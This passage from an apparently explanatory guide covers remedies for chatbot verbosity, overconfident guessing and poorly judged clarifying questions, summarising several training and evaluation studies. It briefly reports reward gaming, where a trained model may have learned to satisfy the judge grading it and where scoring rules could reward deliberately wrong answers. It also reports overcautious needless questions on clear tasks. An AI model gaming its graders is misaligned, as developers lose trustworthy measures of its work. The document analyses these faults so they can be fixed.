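2. Take a set of replies and make a longer version, a hedged version and a version that asks a question first, keeping the facts the same. Check which versions the raters and the reward model score higher.
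3. Repeat the suspected stage from the same starting point with one change, such as a reward that ignores length. If excess length falls and overconfidence doesn't, the two faults have at least partly separate causes.

Someone who can only prompt a finished chatbot can still investigate why it guesses by asking the same questions with and without a stated penalty for errors. If the chatbot guesses much less when the penalty is stated, part of its guessing is a default that a prompt can change. If it keeps guessing and its score falls below zero, its confidence is miscalibrated, and the prompt alone won't be enough to fix that.

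## How to correct one failure without causing another

A developer can try to correct these faults with a setting, a prompt, a filter on finished answers or more training, roughly in order of increasing cost. Any of these remedies can cause the opposite fault. A chatbot corrected for asking too few clarifying questions may start to ask too many, and one corrected for guessing may start to withhold answers it knows.

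### Counting useful and needless questions

Suppose a chatbot receives 40 ambiguous questions and 60 clear ones. A developer changes it so that it asks for clarification on 60% of the ambiguous questions, up from 10%, and on 30% of the clear ones, up from 2%. These invented rates give the following counts.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful clarifying questions | 4 | 24 | +20 |
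| Needless clarifying questions | 1.2 | 18 | +16.8 |
| All clarifying questions | 5.2 | 42 | +36.8 |
| Share that are useful | 77% | 57% | −20 points |

A developer who tested only ambiguous questions would report a sixfold improvement and miss the fifteenfold rise in needless clarifying questions. If users gain g points when an ambiguity is resolved and lose c points whenever they reply to a clarifying question, the change adds 20g − 36.8c points. It helps users on balance if g is more than 1.84 times c.

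The mix of questions matters just as much. If only 10 of the 100 questions were ambiguous, the same change would add 5 useful questions and 25.2 needless ones, and g would have to be about six times c. The example is also optimistic, because it assumes that every clarifying question about an ambiguous request addresses the right ambiguity.

### Settings and prompts

The easiest way to shorten long answers is with a setting, such as the one OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, which lets developers choose low, medium or high verbosity without rewriting the prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* demonstrates it on a request for a program that sorts a million random numbers. At low verbosity, GPT-5-mini wrote a plain script and used 575 output tokens. At medium, it added more timings, a check and some notes, and used 943 tokens. At high, it added a second sorting method, command-line options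 and usage examples, and used 2,381 tokens. These counts are higher than the visible text accounts for, probably because they include hidden reasoning.

OpenAI concludes that the length setting changes how long answers are without making them less correct, but it tested only two tasks, once at each level. One was writing a poem, which has no correct answer, and the other was writing an easy program. Instructions to be brief have had mixed effects on accuracy, so a developer should check the setting on harder questions.

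The verbosity setting also doesn't distinguish additions a user needs from those they don't. Low verbosity may remove the history of basketball from one reply and a necessary explanation from another. According to OpenAI's help pages, verbosity influences the level of detail without imposing a hard limit. A separate token limit does impose one, but it can cut a reply off mid-sentence.

For ambiguous and underspecified questions, the equivalent remedy is a prompt that tells the model when to ask. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, Microsoft and the University of Maryland, 2024) treats a conversation as a partially observed decision process. The user has a goal, but the chatbot sees only what the user writes. Each chatbot reply is an action, and each user response reveals a little more of the goal. The chatbot should choose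 replies that make the whole conversation as useful as possible, even if the first reply contains no answer.

Suppose a user asks, "Is my outfit appropriate for the event?" Answering "Yes, it is!" is quick but has no basis. A long reply that covers every dress code leaves the user to find the relevant part. If the model asks what the user is wearing and what the dress code is, it can give a useful answer after one extra turn.

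Herlihy and colleagues tested GPT-4 with simulated users who wanted film recommendations. Without special instructions, GPT-4 usually recommended films immediately, even when the request left out nearly all of the user's preferences. In one prompt, the researchers told it to ask about important details only if they were missing, and otherwise to answer. For the vaguest requests, the films it then recommended matched more of the user's preferences. For complete requests, it behaved much as before.

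The prompt also tended to make GPT-4 ask more than three questions at once when requests were vaguest. In Shaikh and colleagues' experiment, a similar instruction made GPT-3.5 ask more follow-up questions than people did. Herlihy and colleagues' simulated users answered whatever they could, but real users may lose patience and leave.

The researchers also tried learning from past conversations when to ask. For each new request, their system found the five most similar earlier requests, averaged how well each type of reply had worked on them, and prompted GPT-4 to use the type with the highest average. This did slightly better than the fixed prompt, though the earlier conversations were simulated too. If the users in a company's logs differ from its future users, the fixed prompt may be safer.

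### Choosing which answers to show

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and hide answers that are likely to be wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, October 2026) compares this with training the model to abstain, using the open model Qwen3-14B and short factual questions.

Their scoring rule has a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 − t points, a wrong one loses t, and "I don't know" scores zero. As with Kalai and colleagues' open rubric, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. The main tests used thresholds of 65% and 85%. A wrong answer loses about twice as much as a right one earns at the 65% threshold, and about six times as much at 85%.

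They tried two ways of choosing which answers to show. For the first, a simple filter, they asked the original model whether its own answer was true, corrected the resulting probability using 500 other questions, and showed the answer only if the corrected probability exceeded the threshold. The second was a learned selector, trained on 8,000 of the model's answers, each marked right or wrong.

The alternative was reinforcement learning, in which a model generates replies, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The researchers trained four versions of the model this way, three times each. The table shows the versions' results on the TriviaQA test, converted to answers per 100 questions and averaged over the two thresholds.

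| Method | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | No answer shown | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 45 | 34 | 21 | −0.141 |
| Simple filter | 16 | 5 | 80 | 0.024 |
| Best version trained to abstain | 21 | 6 | 72 | 0.009 |
| Learned selector | 26 | 4 | 69 | 0.042 |

The selector showed about 11 more right answers than the simple filter and no more wrong ones. Compared with the original model, it showed about 30 fewer wrong answers but also about 19 fewer right ones. That is a good trade when errors are as serious as these thresholds imply, but a poor one for someone who can easily check the answers.

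The results for reinforcement learning were inconclusive, because differences between the four versions changed direction from one training run to another. One difficulty, according to Terven and colleagues, is that training compares each reply's score with the scores of other replies to the same question. If the model answers every time, a higher threshold lowers all the scores equally, so the comparison doesn't change. The model then can't learn that errors have become more serious until it happens to abstain.

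Training a selector was also faster, taking about 40 minutes compared with about two hours for each reinforcement-learning run, although the two methods used different amounts of data. The selector adds a checking step to every answer, but this takes much less computation than the ten extra replies that belief-augmented generation needs.

The selector worked less well on questions unlike those it was trained on. On NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches, 43% of the answers it showed were marked wrong, and it scored −0.012, below the zero that a system would score by never answering.

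Some of those marks were wrong because the automatic grader required answers to match the wording of the key. A reviewer assisted by ChatGPT judged 40 of 62 sampled "errors" to be correct, but the sample wasn't random, so the proportion doesn't apply to the whole test. Correcting these marks raised the selector's score on NQ-Open to −0.004, too close to zero to show whether it was better than giving no answers. The TriviaQA result barely changed.

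### Training for shorter answers

A developer who can retrain the model can subtract points for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an experiment that did this with a small Llama model. The reward for each reply was

reward = score from the reward model − λ × (tokens ÷ 100),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers trained the model four times at each of three strengths. The table compares no penalty with the strongest one.

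| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Mean stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

A length penalty made answers 17% shorter, but the model became more confident and less accurate, and its confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused these changes. The researchers suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which would make answers sound more confident.

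A developer who checked only length and accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU could easily have concluded that the penalty had no drawbacks, because MMLU accuracy didn't change. The researchers surveyed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training. None of the papers reported enough evidence to rule out that the method had replaced the old bias with a new one.

In a retest, a published method that removes the effect of length from reward scores reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts together. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the correction made all four of the newer reward models favour shorter answers, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original length bias.

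One way to limit the damage is to penalise length only in correct answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a method of this kind, which Arora and Zanette proposed in 2025 for shortening a model's reasoning. A wrong answer earns zero, and a right one earns

reward = 1 − α × f,

where α is the strength of the penalty and f rises from 0 to 1 as the response gets longer. The method judges length against other correct responses to the same question, so a hard problem can have a longer solution. With α = 0.5, a correct response of average length earns 0.75. One that is longer by one standard deviation earns 0.63, and one that is shorter by the same amount earns 0.87.

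A short wrong answer can't score higher than a long right one under this rule. But the rule has two drawbacks for a chatbot. It works only for questions whose answers a program can check, and it still encourages guessing because "I don't know" earns zero, the same as a wrong answer.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports better results from rescaling rewards by length. Ordinary preference training doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on the chat test Arena-Hard, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With rescaled rewards, the average was 1,178 tokens and the model's score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. During training, answers first grew longer, then shrank as the quality score levelled off. Scores can therefore improve without longer answers, but these figures don't show whether the model's confidence or factual accuracy changed.

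### Training on what happens after the question

Raters who see one reply at a time can't judge whether a clarifying question will lead to a better answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, therefore continued the conversation before deciding which reply was better:

1. The model proposes several clarifying questions and one direct answer.
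2. For each plausible meaning of the user's question, a simulated user replies to each clarifying question.
3. The model gives its final answer to each simulated user.
4. The reply that leads to the right answer for the most users wins. If a clarifying question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

Suppose three people ask for the most points scored in an NBA game. One means by a player, one by a team and one by both teams combined. Answering "100" satisfies only the first person. Asking "By a player, a team or both teams?" can satisfy all three, so training favours the question. If all three had meant a player, the two replies would tie, and training would break the tie in favour of "100".

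The measure of success was F1, which combines the share of wanted answers that a system gave with the share of its answers that were wanted. With Llama 3, a version that always answered directly scored 24.8 out of 100. A version that always asked a clarifying question scored 30.9 when trained on preferences from an ordinary reward model, and 36.5 when trained on preferences from the simulated conversations. A version that could choose whether to ask did so 57% of the time and scored 29.1.

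Always asking for clarification raised F1 by 11.7 points on clear questions and 12.5 on ambiguous ones, so resolving ambiguity can't explain the whole gain. The simulated users knew the answer they were supposed to want, and their replies may have contained hints. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer itself, but the remaining replies could still narrow the possibilities. Real users who don't know the answer can't give such hints.

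The version that could choose whether to ask or answer was also poor at recognising ambiguity. With Llama 2, its choices matched human labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices that asked equally often. It was better at recognising questions it could answer correctly without help. Zhang and colleagues had shown that a model can learn from future turns to ask better questions, but their model was still poor at judging when users needed one.

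### Rewarding the right clarifying question

Another approach rewards a model for asking about the specific details that are missing. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, built a test called AskBench from ordinary exam questions. In half of its 800 conversations, a model has removed important details from the opening question. In one example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and sudden chest pain becomes a question about "a patient" with chest pain. A hidden checklist records what is missing. The other half begin with a false claim that the model being tested should correct.

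A judge model reads each reply, compares it with the checklist and supplies the reward for training.

| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2 |
| Asks about nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the missing details | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | 1 |
| Gives the right answer on the last turn | 1 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the last turn | −1 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2 |

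Zhao and colleagues used these rewards to train a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. On questions with missing details, its accuracy rose from 33% to 62%. It obtained every missing detail before 68% of its final answers, up from 21%. In 3% of conversations, it asked a question after it already had everything on the checklist.

The side effects were larger elsewhere. A version trained to correct false claims asked a redundant question in 46% of the conversations that began with a false claim. On IN3, a separate set of vague and clear tasks, the original model had answered every clear task directly. The version trained on missing details answered 62.5% of them directly, and the version trained on false claims answered 50%. All the reported rates for clear tasks are multiples of one eighth, so there were probably only eight such tasks, which is enough to suggest a problem but too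 few to estimate its rate reliably.

A likely explanation is that the training used only questions with something missing or false, so the model got no practice at answering clear questions right away. An obvious change to test would be to add clear questions and reward the model for answering them immediately.

The training method also matters. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model to imitate sample conversations instead of using rewards, its accuracy on questions with missing details rose to only 43%, and its score on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, fell from 0.526 to 0.247. Training with rewards raised the HealthBench score to 0.606.

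Some of the other gains are hard to believe. The version trained to correct false claims scored 78% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, up from 31% and ahead of GPT-4.1's 70%. That training is unlikely to teach a small model so much science. The same judge set the training rewards and graded the test, so the model may have learned to satisfy the judge. The results on missing details are more reliable, since two other judges each agreed with the original judge on 98% of the final answers in 50 sampled conversations.

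A prompt alone achieved more than half of the main gain. The prompt instructed the model to ask for missing information as an expert would, and to answer directly if nothing was missing. The model reached 49% accuracy on questions with missing details and still answered every clear task on IN3 directly. A developer should therefore try a prompt before paying for training.

### Rewarding honest confidence

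Training that rewards only right answers gives a model no reason to report doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier term. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

reward = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × (−q²) = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

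The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so stating the true probability maximizes the average reward. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 for stating 60%, 0.27 for stating either 30% or 90%, and 0.20 for stating 100%.

With honest confidence, the expected reward is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If the reward consisted only of the Brier term, the model could avoid any penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

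A logarithmic penalty has a similar weakness, even with a point for each right answer. A model that reports 60% confidence in an answer that is 60% likely to be right would score 0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 on average, or about −0.07. It would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would score zero. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works only with penalties that have a suitable upper limit, as the Brier score does.

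The table compares the Brier reward with an ordinary reward for correctness, each used to train Qwen2.5 7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The averages for other subjects come from six further tests.

| | Correctness only | With Brier term | Brier term, no written analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% | 61.7% |
| ECE | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Average length | 92 tokens | 249 tokens | 113 tokens |
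| Accuracy, other subjects | 53.9% | 56.2% | 56.5% |
| ECE, other subjects | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

The model trained only for correctness was right 63% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, so it must have stated nearly 100% confidence every time. The Brier term almost eliminated this calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On other subjects, the calibration error is still large, at 0.21, so the confidence figures need checking before anyone relies on them there.

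Responses became nearly three times as long, mostly because the model wrote an analysis of its doubts before stating its confidence. Omitting the analysis removed most of the extra length and kept most of the benefit. A chatbot company can also hide the analysis from users, but it still pays to generate it.

Another version, trained on mathematics, first imitated 500 sample analyses. It had the best calibration of all, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training. As with AskBench, training by imitation damaged abilities the developer wasn't trying to change.

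The Brier reward doesn't train a model to abstain. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a positive reward, 0.01 on average, if the model states 10%, so the model still guesses but also states how likely the guess is to be right. The developer then has to decide which answers to show and how to word the rest. If an accurate model hedged as often as Mielke and colleagues' retrained BlenderBot, it would express doubt about many correct answers.

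### A paired test plan

Each measure of improvement needs a second measure that would get worse if the remedy went too far.

| Intended improvement | Opposite measure |
|---|---|
| Less text beyond the shortest sufficient answer, as Borisov and colleagues measure it | Necessary points missing from answers to questions that need an explanation |
| More clarifying questions on ambiguous questions | Clarifying questions on clear ones, or after the user has supplied everything needed |
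| Fewer wrong answers shown | Right answers withheld |
| Fewer wrong answers with high confidence or no hedge | Right answers with low confidence or a hedge |
| Better results on the subject used for tuning | Accuracy on other subjects, including questions without multiple-choice options |

1. Before making the change, decide how much worse each opposite measure may get. Base the limits on what a needless question, a missing answer and an error would each mean for the users.
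2. Run the old and new versions on the same fresh questions, using the same prompt and settings as the real chatbot. Include at least 100 clear questions. An asking rate of 30% then has a margin of error of about nine points either way.
3. Measure every row of the table, even if the change targets only one. The length penalty did its worst damage to confidence and factual accuracy.
4. Convert the rates into counts for the mix of questions that users actually send, as in the example of 100 questions.
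5. Start with the cheapest remedy, and move to a more expensive one only if the first misses its target or exceeds a limit. Change one thing at a time, so that any new fault has a known cause.
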